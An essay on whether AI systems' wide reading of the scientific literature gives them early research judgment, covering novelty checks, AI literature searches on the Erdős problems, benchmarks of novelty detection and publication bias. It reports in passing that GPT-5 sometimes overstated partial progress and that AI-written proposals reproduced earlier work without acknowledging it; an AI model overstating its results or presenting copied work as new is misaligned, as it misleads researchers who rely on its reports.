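# Breadth of Knowledge as an Early Advantage for AI in Research Judgment

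## What research judgment is and why wide reading might give it to AI early

Research judgment, which scientists often call research taste, is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, promising approaches and informative experiments, and to drop bad ones. Many AI forecasters expect it to be the last research skill that AI acquires, well after coding, data analysis and writing. A less common view is that it could come early. Large language models have absorbed far more of the scientific record than any person could read, and much of judging a project seems to consist of knowing that record.

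Suppose a battery chemist has money for one project this year and a list of five. The chemist gives the list to a model that has read every relevant paper. According to the model, a Japanese group already carried out the first project in the 1990s, under a different name. The second relies on a coating that three laboratories tried and abandoned because it cracked. The third has looked hopeless because there was no way to measure corrosion inside a sealed cell, but engineers who inspect ship hulls have a method that might transfer. Within a few minutes, and before any lab work, the model has ruled out two projects and ranked the other three.

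Research judgment combines four tasks. A novelty check establishes whether an idea, or an equivalent, already exists. Recognising past failures means seeing that a plan resembles one that failed and knowing why that one failed. Connecting fields means applying a method or finding from one literature to a problem in another. Ranking directions means ordering the remaining options by their likely yield. Novelty and past failure largely concern what has already happened, so a complete enough record would settle most questions about them. Ranking is a forecast, and no paper contains the answer because nobody has run the experiment yet.

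Execution is everything that follows the choice: writing the code, running the experiments, proving the theorems, analysing the results and writing them up. The border between judgment and execution is not sharp, and people draw it in different places. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, confines taste to judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) adds decisions in the middle of a project, such as which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *My research process*, includes all the intuitions that guide good decisions throughout a project. The wider the definition, the less obvious it is that reading would supply the skill, since a model that has read about every published battery may still not know how to interpret a strange voltage curve.

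### Recall and search

Breadth means how much of the recorded literature, across all fields, a model has absorbed in training or can find by search.

During training, a model processes a huge amount of text, including papers, abstracts, textbooks and people's arguments about them, and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. Each error leads to small adjustments in billions of numerical settings called parameters. After training, the model keeps only the effect of the text on these parameters, not a library of the text itself. It can therefore reliably recall a finding repeated in a thousand papers, but may garble or miss a negative result from one obscure thesis. It lacks anything published after its training ended, a point called its cutoff, and may retain little even of a paper published earlier. In the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post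 about testing models on existing safety papers, commenters noted that most of the papers were older than most of the models' cutoffs, yet one was "pretty sure" that no model had memorised them.

A model with a search tool can find papers published as recently as yesterday, and it can quote them exactly because it reads them in its context. But it finds only papers that match its queries. It would find the ship inspectors' method only if it first thought to search outside battery chemistry, and that idea has to come from recall.

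Two experiments from late 2026 give some idea of how much each kind of access helps. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that take a series of actions on their own) a frozen collection of papers from 2025 and earlier and had them write research proposals. The collections ranged from about 30,000 papers on automated research to about 95,000 on code generation. The team then compared the proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. Two of the six models had finished training before 2026, so they could not have seen those later papers. These two matched more of the human ideas than the newer models, which might have seen the papers. The models also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of memory, but it is evidence against assuming that a model can use whatever its training data contained.

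Kanke's experiment offers some evidence on whether searching the literature improves a model's forecasts. Six models worked as agents on recent papers about language processing. For each paper, an agent read the text and code, searched the literature, proposed five small experiments and forecast whether each would pass a threshold. A fresh copy of the same model then made the same forecasts from only the paper and the written descriptions of the experiments. The agents' forecasts were not measurably more accurate than the fresh copy's. Kanke had deliberately picked papers so new that little follow-up work existed, and search may well help more on an older topic.

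### The argument for early judgment

The case for expecting judgment first has four steps.

1. Good research judgment depends largely on knowing what people have already tried and how it turned out.
2. Language models hold more of that record than any person.
3. A verdict on a project takes minutes, while carrying the project out takes weeks, and over weeks small errors compound.
4. AI could therefore judge research well before it can carry out long projects reliably.

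Nobody appears to have published these steps as one argument. Different people have written about individual steps for their own purposes, and at least one of them leans toward the opposite conclusion.

Advice to students already links research judgment to knowledge of how past ideas fared. John Schulman writes in *How to do research* that taste develops by watching, over time, which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. Schulman's first tip for speeding this up is to read many papers and assess them critically. A model's training data contains decades of this history. But Schulman was advising people who would also run experiments, and offered reading as one of several ways to learn faster. This advice supports the premise that reading helps, which is weaker than the argument needs. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises*, recommends substitutes for trying ideas, such as having a respected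 mentor rate a list of them. Olah concedes that this feedback is generally worse than trying the idea, but a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of it. If people can develop taste from plentiful but noisy evidence, a model might be able to as well.

The best-known statement of the claim that models have more knowledge than any person comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who told Dwarkesh Patel in the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth, human experts at least." Tao was describing the models of early 2026, which later models have overtaken. Tao envisioned moderately competent AIs using this breadth to map out whole fields and make the easy observations, after which human experts would work on the hard parts that remained. Tao did not infer that breadth brings judgment, and gave a reason to doubt it: whether an idea proves fruitful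 depends on the future and on which ideas a scientific culture happens to adopt. Tao also pointed out that a model retains nothing about a problem once the session ends, so its breadth does not grow with practice as a researcher's does.

Tao's working habits give some support to the premise about time. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) reports a talk in which Tao described literature searches that once took hours or weeks and now take minutes. A verdict also takes fewer steps than a project, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and nobody repairs mistakes. A verdict that needs five steps is right with probability 0.99^5, or about 95%, while a project of 300 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Real agents do check and repair their work, and their disadvantage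 on long tasks has been shrinking. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its models could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. Speed by itself is also a weak reason to rely on AI for research judgment.

Ozzie Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* comes closest to the conclusion. Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, argues that software for high-level strategic thinking is more feasible than people assume. He remarks in passing that such systems "might excel at prioritizing AI safety research directions" without being able to do the technical work. In support, he says that the most trusted commentators rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, with no privileged access. This is compatible with the argument from breadth, but Gooen emphasizes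 analysis and does not base the remark on how much a model has read.

### Why most forecasts put execution first

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of how AI will automate its own development, follows the usual order. Its first stage ends with an "Automated Coder" that can replace a project's entire coding staff, and its second ends with an AI whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher. Steve Newman (2025) writes in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that choosing better experiments is "a relatively advanced skill" that will probably emerge well after the skill of implementing them.

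Newman was criticising *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast that imagined the reverse, an AI far better than people at selecting experiments and worse than people at implementing them. The forecast was answering the objection that if implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, then making everything else instantaneous at most doubles the number of experiments. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody can accelerate limits the gain from accelerating the rest. But progress also depends on the value of each experiment, so if better selection triples the average value, progress triples with the same number of experiments. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research taste, similarly argues that the skill matters because a model that picks the right experiment gets more insight from the same computing power.

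Newman replied that AI development involves too many different activities for progress to be a simple product of two factors. In a follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman acknowledged having misread parts of the forecast, in particular the meaning of "superhuman AI researcher". In any case, the imagined AI was meant to illustrate a point about speed, and its inventors did not predict that it would exist.

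The main reason for putting execution first is feedback. Code passes or fails its tests within seconds, so developers can let a model make thousands of attempts and reward the ones that work, a method called reinforcement learning. A research direction may take months or years to prove itself, and even then people argue about the result. Nanda likewise warns human researchers that how fast they learn depends on their feedback loops, which are very slow for taste. Tao doubted that reinforcement learning would ever work for judging the worth of scientific ideas the way it does for narrower problems. Newman adds that existing benchmarks consist mostly of tidy, self-contained tasks, and that the tasks that are easy to measure are probably the ones that are easy to train. In *You can't skip exploration*, Oliver Sourbut develops the further argument that taste comes from experimenting in a field.

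Gooen responds to the point about feedback by arguing that models have also improved at parts of coding that no test can check, such as whether a program is elegant and easy to maintain. As of June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. It also suggested that taste may be "just another AI capability", one that systems fail at for a while and then master.

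Some of the disagreement comes from people using different thresholds. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the first stage ends when coding is fully automated, and the second ends when AI taste equals the best human's. A model could give the battery chemist useful advice long before either point. The forecast allows for this because it leaves open how good AI taste will be when coding is fully automated. The better that taste is, the faster the second stage goes.

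### How researchers score judgment

To score a choice, a tester needs a reference standard that identifies the better option. The simplest format shows a judge two proposals and asks which is better. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge picks the better option by that standard, and guessing gives 50%. A judge who guesses on 100 pairs will get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time, so a score of 57% would be little evidence of skill. With a longer list, guessing is right less often. A random first choice among the chemist's five projects is right 20% of the time, though a full ranking of the five can still be scored as ten pairs.

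Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the person had the better idea. A score near 50% on this test means that the model tied with the human decisions, not that it was guessing. Anthropic had selected those decisions because they left room for improvement, and it says the test is not a like-for-like comparison between people and models.

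The best check on a model's research judgment is an outcome, such as which of two experiments works better when somebody runs both. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes forecasting such outcomes from choosing the next direction for a particular project. Choosing a direction is closer to what researchers do all day, but it is harder to grade because nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as how quickly a paper gathers citations or what experts prefer.

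When no outcome is available, the standard is agreement among people. If two experienced reviewers agree on 70 of 100 pairs, a model that agrees with one of them on 70 is doing as well as the other reviewer. Zhong and colleagues apply the same principle to whole research communities. On their measure of shared ideas, human papers from 2026 score only about 11% to 14% against one another, depending on the field, so a model's score of 5% is much better than it sounds. But this standard rewards generic judgment that repeats common opinion, and it can penalise a model for being right about a project that the experts underrated.

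## Checking whether an idea is new

The battery chemist's first project failed its novelty check because a Japanese group had already done it under a different name. If breadth helps with any part of research judgment, it should help with this check, since published work often shows whether an idea is new.

Suppose the project is a polymer coating that keeps a lithium electrode from corroding. The checker first splits the idea into claims that a paper could confirm or contradict: that this polymer sticks to lithium, that it lets ions through, and that a coated electrode lasts longer. Without this step, the checker can miss prior work when no single paper contains the whole idea but three papers contain one claim each. The checker then recalls or searches for papers that might already make these claims. Later steps cannot make up for a paper missed at this stage.

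Next, the checker matches the claims against the candidates. The Japanese group may have written about a "passivation film" without using the word "coating". A checker that compares only words will miss the paper, and one that matches too loosely will pair any two papers about thin layers on metal. Finally, the checker decides how much overlap counts. If the group used a different polymer at a higher temperature, some chemists would call the project finished and others would call it a sensible follow-up, even if they agreed on all the facts.

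### Forgotten solutions to the Erdős problems

The best evidence that breadth helps comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across a similar number of papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website and marking each one as open or solved. "Open" often meant only that nobody connected with the site knew of a solution.

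Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the Erdős problems site in October 2025 and thought that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Erdős and a co-author had posed it in a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations, so searching the citing papers by hand for a solution would have taken a very long time. Sawhney gave ChatGPT a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

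Some of these finds required much more than a good search engine. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of researchers' reports on using the model, describes several in detail. Problem 515 is to determine whether, for certain functions f, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) stays finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper settles this without mentioning Erdős or the problem. It deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F belongs to a wider family called subharmonic functions. The function λ log|f| is one of them, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ). A search for the integral in the problem would probably never have turned up the paper.

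For Problem 750, GPT-5 had to supply a missing step. Erdős asked whether a certain kind of network exists in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. A 1982 theorem gives a network in which any m points include (1−ε)m that split into two sides, with no links inside either side. The larger side therefore has at least (1−ε)m/2 points. GPT-5 noticed this by itself while searching, which gave a partial answer to the problem. The solution to Problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the published review of that paper did not mention it. Most of the work behind the solution was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

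These are successes at both retrieval and matching. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that ChatGPT finds references and connections that Google Scholar cannot, because Google Scholar does not search by meaning. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

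### Old solutions and new proofs

News reports about AI and the Erdős problems have often confused finding an old solution with proving a new result. According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved by February 2026, mostly through literature search. Terence Tao's public wiki tracks the contributions by type, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied its entries up to June 30, 2026. The rows may overlap, so adding them could count a problem twice.

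| AI contribution | Distinct problems |
|---|---|
| Searched for earlier or related literature | 77 |
| Worked with little human help; nobody found comparable literature | 57 |
| Worked with little human help; somebody found comparable literature afterwards | 24 |
| Worked with little human help, building on literature already known | 37 |
| Worked with significant human help | 116 |

By mid-2026, literature search was no longer AI's main contribution. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. But the evidence about breadth comes from what AI found in the literature and from cases in which people thought they had a new proof and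 were wrong.

Quite a few AI solutions to Erdős problems turned out to have precedents. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for Problem 333 and said that, as far as he knew, it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the wiki's tally, AI systems working mostly alone and without a known precedent contributed to 81 problems, and for 24 of them (about 30%) somebody later found comparable literature.

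A large project at Google DeepMind had the same difficulty. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) went through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and settled 13. Eight already had solutions in the literature. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. A week after first posting the paper, the team reclassified one more result as a rediscovery, which left five that seemed new. By August, Quanta Magazine put the number at four.

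Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without recognising it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* contains a clear example. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had been curious about for years. After several failures, including an invented answer from an online forum, the model produced an elegant proof that a certain quantity is at least n/2, rounded down. The two researchers then showed without AI that this bound is exact. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. A model asked for a proof may not check whether one already exists, so it is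 worth asking about that separately.

People miss old work too, even their own. For a February 2026 challenge called First Proof, eleven mathematicians chose research questions whose proofs they had not published, and tried the questions on language models to make sure the answers were not in the training data. A partial proof of one question soon turned up anyway, in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who had contributed the question.

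The Erdős problems are close to an ideal case for a novelty check. Each one is a precise statement, so a mathematician can verify that an old theorem implies it. Overlap is also easy to judge when a full solution either exists or does not. However, the tallies count only the solutions the models found. Nobody knows how many published solutions the models missed, so it is unclear how far to trust a search that finds nothing.

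### Detecting a reworded idea

A tester can measure how much a search misses only by knowing in advance that there is something to find. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran such a test on models from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked two models to detect the copying. When a model was given both the proposal and the source paper, it recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. From memory alone, the rates were 1% and 33%, and GPT-4o had the advantage of having written the disguised versions. The test included no original proposals, so it did not measure false alarms.

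Retrieval was the weak step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match a proposal to its source quite well, but it almost never named the source without help. Search tools and models have improved a lot since then, as the Erdős finds show, but Erdős had stated those problems plainly and nobody had disguised them.

In the better-known half of their study, Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI systems and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts judged that 36% of the documents either matched an existing method point by point or took a large part of their method from two or three earlier works. The figure was 24% counting only the cases that the source papers' authors confirmed. The software that wrote most of the documents used a search engine and a model to compare each proposal with similar papers, but this novelty check discarded only about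 1% of proposals. One document that passed described a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of its method matched that paper too. Expert reviewers in a previous study had read the same document and missed the resemblance, probably because nobody had told them to look for it.

The 24% is hard to interpret because nobody gave these experts human-written proposals to check under the same instructions, and experts told to find plagiarism will tend to find some. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the source paper lowered an expert's similarity score by two points or more on a five-point scale. Still, the gap between 1% and 24% is too large to blame on suspicious experts, so the automatic check was letting through a lot of old work.

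More recent systems do better, at least in controlled conditions. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, take a paper and a collection of earlier work, add something to the collection that makes the paper less novel, and check whether its novelty score falls. This avoids having to decide how novel the paper really is. In the simplest test, they add a copy of the paper itself. In the hardest, they reword the paper's claims and scatter them across several other papers in the collection.

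One method that takes little compute represents each paper as a point in space, with similar papers close together, and scores novelty by the distance to the nearest neighbour. The score fell in 100% of tests with an exact copy and 99% with a paraphrase, but only 66% when Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of the claims. The novelty check from *The AI Scientist*, an early automated research system, detected exact copies 70% of the time and scattered claims 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. OpenNovelty, which uses language models to write an assessment with cited evidence, did better on scattered claims. It detected 76% to 78% of them, along with every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases, and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Splitting an idea into claims evidently helps, though not every system that does so performs well.

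These collections held only one or two thousand papers each, far fewer than the real literature, and Liu and Zhai had planted the overlap. They also tested 197 real cases in which a peer reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding the earlier work lowered the nearest-neighbour score in only 25% of cases. But it was typically the eighth-closest paper in the collection, so a method that looked at the closest 20 would have included it more than half the time. Liu and Zhai did not run OpenNovelty on these cases, so its performance on real disputes is unknown.

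### What an empty search is worth

If a model reports that somebody has already done the chemist's project, the chemist can check the paper, but a search that finds nothing leaves no paper to check. Bloom and Tao began posting such empty searches on the Erdős site, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls them a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the idea is new. Let r be the probability that the search finds existing work if there is any, and assume that it never reports a false match. An idea can then survive the search in two ways. Either it is new, with probability p, or it is old and the search missed it, with probability (1−p)(1−r). After an empty search, the probability that it is new is

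p / (p + (1−p)(1−r)).

If 50 of 100 ideas are new, a search that catches 90% of the old ones (r = 0.9) removes 45 and leaves 55 ideas. Finding no match therefore raises the probability that an idea is new from 0.50 to 0.91. With r = 0.6, the search removes 30 and leaves 70, so the probability rises only to 0.71. The search rates that Gupta and Pruthi measured, 0.51 and 0.69, give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.76. OpenNovelty's rate for scattered claims would give about 0.81 if it held up in the real literature.

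The starting probability matters as much as the search. If only 20 of the 100 ideas are new, a search with r = 0.6 that finds nothing leaves the probability that an idea is new below 0.4, so the idea is still probably old. Someone who has just thought of something simple in a crowded field is in this position. Sawhney reasoned similarly about Problem 339, which looked too approachable to still be unsolved.

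Problem 728 is an example of this calculation. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof, and a forum participant, KoishiChan, looked for an earlier one. KoishiChan had often found old solutions to problems that people credited to AI, but found none this time. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concludes that an earlier proof can't be ruled out. About 30% of the problems that AI solved with no known precedent later turned out to have one, so 0.7 is a reasonable and perhaps generous initial estimate of the probability that the proof is new. The empty search raises this to about 0.96 if KoishiChan finds existing proofs 90% of the time, or 0.85 if the rate is 60%, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

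A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If each search catches 60% of old ideas (r = 0.6), two independent searches would together catch 84%, and finding nothing in either would raise the probability that the idea is new from 0.50 to 0.86. Two runs of the same model with similar queries will probably overlook many of the same papers, so a person with a different background, or a search in another language, may help more than a third run. No search will find work that nobody wrote down, which includes most failed experiments.

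### How much overlap counts

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested whether models can judge an idea's novelty once the relevant papers have been found. They took papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers rated each submission's novelty, and used a language model to turn them into RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 short descriptions of research ideas. The models received each idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers and graded its novelty from 1 ("not novel") to 5.

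The seven models graded the ideas badly. The test portion had 277 ideas, including 15 with the lowest grade, and no model gave any of those 15 that grade. GPT-5 got the best score, 17.2 out of 100 on macro F1, which gives each of the five grades equal weight. Choosing grades at random would score about 18. GPT-5's grades were off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would be off by only 0.86. Yet the models' written reasons were good. GPT-5 made about 90% of the points that the reviewers had made about what was already known, and almost never invented any. It identified the overlap with earlier work but, unlike the reviewers, judged the rest new enough for a middling grade.

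But reviewers' ratings are a doubtful standard for novelty. ICLR asked for ratings of "novelty and significance" together, and Liu and Zhai found that these ratings mostly follow a paper's overall quality. Among papers whose reviewers agreed on a very high or very low rating, the novelty rating matched the decision to accept or reject at least 93% of the time. One automated system's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, and the correlation was still 0.68 after Liu and Zhai replaced the literature it had retrieved with literature for a random other paper. The system was predicting the paper's overall quality without using earlier work. RINoBench therefore shows that these models disagreed with reviewers and rarely rated ideas as old, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudged novelty.

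### Ideas that are new but obvious

An idea can be new and still not be worth pursuing. Perhaps nobody has tested the chemist's coating at exactly 41 degrees, but any chemist could think of doing so. Reading the literature can show whether an idea has been tried. It helps less directly in judging whether the idea is non-obvious and broad enough to matter, which depends on what other researchers would have thought of and what the answer would change.

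*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared models with experts on this second kind of question. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Models received the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts and two model judges decided which was less obvious, GPT-5.5's best question or the one the human researchers had pursued. The experts did not know which question came from the model.

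| Judge | Preferred the human question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The format of the test makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The model judges scored one human question and five from GPT-5.5 together, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher than the human one. A judge that ranked the six at random, without ties, would have given GPT-5.5 the win five times out of six, or 83%, so Gemini's 82% is compatible with having no preference. The experts' choices are better evidence. Expert 1 clearly favoured the human questions. Expert 2 chose them 28 times to GPT-5.5's 19, a margin that could easily be luck. The human questions also had an advantage because they came from published papers that were among the most cited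 in their fields.

The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the model judges about this, the judges rated the human question as less tied to its sources in 82% to 90% of cases. The models could identify narrowness but did not count it against a question's novelty unless asked about it. Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness explains the experts' choices, but the evidence is thin. The judges' ratings of narrowness matched Expert 1's choices in 72% to 76% of cases, but given how often each favoured the human question, they would have agreed in 65% to 71% of cases by chance. Agreement with Expert 2 was no better than chance.

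A further test avoids comparing five questions with one. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions, again five at a time. The Gemini judge rated the best of these no more tied to their sources than the human questions, and experts confirmed that they were broader. But the same judge rated them less original and more obvious, and its score for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46 out of 3. A laboratory that used this judge to filter its ideas would tend to keep the narrow questions and discard the broad ones.

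## Recognising an approach that has already failed

The second project on the battery chemist's list relied on a coating that three laboratories had tried and abandoned because it cracked. To warn the chemist about this, a model needs a record of the attempts and why they failed. It also needs some sense of whether the reason still applies.

The word "failed" covers different events. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) separates methodological failures, where the experiment itself was flawed, from null results, where a sound experiment found no effect. In a third group of cases, nobody can tell which it was. If all three laboratories spread the coating too thickly, the idea could still work, but if the coating cracked because the electrode swells during charging and the polymer is too stiff to stretch with it, the idea will probably fail for anyone who tries it.

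A good reason for rejecting a project can later stop applying. Suppose a chemical company has since started selling a softer version of the polymer. The old failure then no longer counts against the project, and it may even have discouraged competitors. A model trained on material about polymers as well as batteries could identify the change, but one with only a record of the coating's failure would wrongly reject the project.

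### Which failures leave a record

Some failures are easy to find. Clinical registries list trials that showed no benefit, and replication studies show which earlier findings did not hold up. Many machine-learning papers include ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether performance drops. Databases list tens of thousands of retracted papers, and people on forums describe what did not work for them.

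Many more failures stay in notebooks, internal logs and abandoned projects. Lee cites a finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research on solid battery electrolytes, where several groups may screen a family of materials and drop it without publishing a negative result. According to *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a statistics paper conceived with help from AI, models also miss the rejected grants and failed ideas that train a scientist, which may partly explain why they seldom propose null hypotheses.

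A model can also overlook a failure that is on record. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, assessed 217 papers that had been retracted or were under suspicion. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another study, three chatbots drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. Newer models with search may do better, but a model relying on its training data will probably recall a much-repeated claim better than its retraction.

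Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. A search of the older psychology literature turns up many supportive experiments, and an AI system that searches carelessly could propose building on them without accounting for a large 2016 replication that found little support for the theory. But the failed replication is famous, and a model trained on a broad range of text should be able to recall it.

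### How publication bias distorts the record

Publication bias is the tendency to publish successful results and leave failures unrecorded. Suppose researchers make 100 attempts at something, 10 succeed, and they publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures.

| | Attempts | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Failures | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Readers see nine successes and nine failures, so they infer a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 10%.

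More generally, let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that researchers publish, and b the share of failures. The success rate in the literature is then

sa / (sa + (1−s)b).

Publication bias multiplies the true odds of success by a/b. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and a/b is 9, so the odds in print are 1 to 1. A reader who knows a/b can divide the published odds by it to recover the true rate. Models have read a lot about publication bias, so in principle they could make this correction, at least for fields where somebody has estimated the ratio. But the correction gives only an average, and the reader still does not know which 81 attempts failed.

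A model is much more likely to know about common mistakes than rare ones, because each failed attempt is another chance for a warning to be published. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of publication, independently of the others, then three attempts leave at least one published record with probability 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%, and ten attempts do so with probability 65%. Finding no record is therefore weak evidence that nobody has failed. If there is an even chance that one group has tried an approach and failed, a perfect search that finds nothing raises the probability that nobody has failed at it only from 50% to 53%.

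Real bias can be stronger than in this example. Lee cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. If both groups tested equally promising hypotheses, positive results were about 30 times as likely as negative ones to reach print (odds of 24 to 1 against about 0.8 to 1). This estimate is probably too high, because researchers may save Registered Reports for riskier ideas. Flexible analysis can also make a failure look like a success, and searching for unpublished failures will not correct a paper that reports a false success.

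Chauhan measures the problem by subtracting the share of published hypotheses that hold up from the share that the literature presents as successful. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses are presented as successful, but only about 36% of a sample of 100 studies replicated, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan argues that AI research systems will widen this gap because search favours positive papers, summaries drop caveats and automated reviewers favour confident claims. The paper assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined 2.18. The multipliers are rough guesses from related research and were not measured on any AI research system, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size.

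It is also unclear how far models absorb this optimism. Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 clinical trials, asking how likely each was to succeed, and comparing the answers with the actual outcomes. Lee expects the models to be too hopeful about the trials that failed, but has not run the experiment.

### Training on failed experiments

The best-known evidence that unpublished failures are useful comes from a 2016 study by Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College, who were making crystals that combine inorganic compounds with organic molecules called amines. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they collected nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of one laboratory's work, including many failures that nobody had digitised. They trained a model to predict which conditions would produce crystals and tested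 it on amines that nobody had tried in these reactions.

ChemistryViews reported that the model's recommendations worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The model's success rate was no lower for amines unlike those in its training data.

The study compared a model with people, not with a second model trained without the failures, so it does not show how much the failures contributed. They must have contributed something, since a model cannot learn to distinguish failures from successes without examples of both. The study is good evidence for keeping records of failures, but it does not show whether wide reading helps, because the model was a small statistical one that was not trained on any papers.

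Bisht and colleagues describe two later studies that come closer to isolating the value of failures. In 2022, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues trained models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. When they changed the mix of outcomes in the training data to match the published literature, which favours successes, the correlation between predictions and results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. The effect was larger with smaller training sets. A few thousand varied examples, including failures, could be more informative than 100,000 similar ones.

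In 2025, Toniato and colleagues started with a model trained on about 396,000 reactions from patents, which was right 52.9% of the time on one family of reactions. Fine-tuning it on 22 successful reactions raised this only to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning on the same 22 successes and 748 negative examples raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, fine-tuning on the successes alone did better than reinforcement learning. Failures seem to be most valuable when successes are scarce, as they usually are in new research. But the negative examples were synthetic, so this is evidence about a training method more than about laboratory records.

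Even a complete log contains only what people thought of trying. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019) describes 557 reactions that three students ran over three years, almost all at pH 8, and logged in a database of unpublished experiments. A model trained on this log would have almost no evidence about what happens at pH 3, and its predictions could easily reflect the laboratory's habits rather than the chemistry.

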